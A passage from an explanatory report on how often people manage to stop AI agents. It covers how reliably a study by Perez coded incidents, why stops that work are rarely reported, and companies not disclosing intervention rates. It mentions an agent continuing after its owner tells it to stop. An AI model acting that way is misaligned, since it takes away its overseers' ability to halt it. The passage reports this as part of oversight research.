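The coding is fairly reliable on whether a stop occurred but less reliable on why. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. They also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it, which weakens any comparison between the rows of the second table. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly harder ones, and changed the coding of five. If he had resolved the disputed cases differently, the share of incidents with no stop would have been about 86%.

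The number of incidents with missing authority is large partly because Perez classed deepfakes and other harmful content spread through platforms as a legal gap. There is also no reliable technology for screening such content in advance, so someone who gave more weight to the technical problem would move many of those incidents to the last column.

### Successful stops are rarely reported

People rarely write about agents they stopped in time. Perez acknowledges that a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to be recorded in the database. Coverage of the escalator accidents shows the same imbalance. The successful stop in Cambridge got a short notice on the city's website, while the death at Davis station was still in the news months later.

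Such selective reporting can greatly distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose 1,000 agents are about to do serious damage and people stop 950 of them in time. If half of the 50 failures become public but only one in 100 of the successes does, readers will hear of 25 failures and nine or ten successes. People will seem to fail more than 70% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. Failures also go unreported when nobody notices them or a company keeps them quiet, so there is no simple way to correct for the bias.

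One case can prove that a failure is possible, such as an agent continuing after its owner tells it to stop. To learn how often it happens, researchers would also need to count the interventions that worked, and companies hold most of those records. When Senator Edward Markey questioned seven self-driving vehicle companies, none disclosed how often its remote assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).
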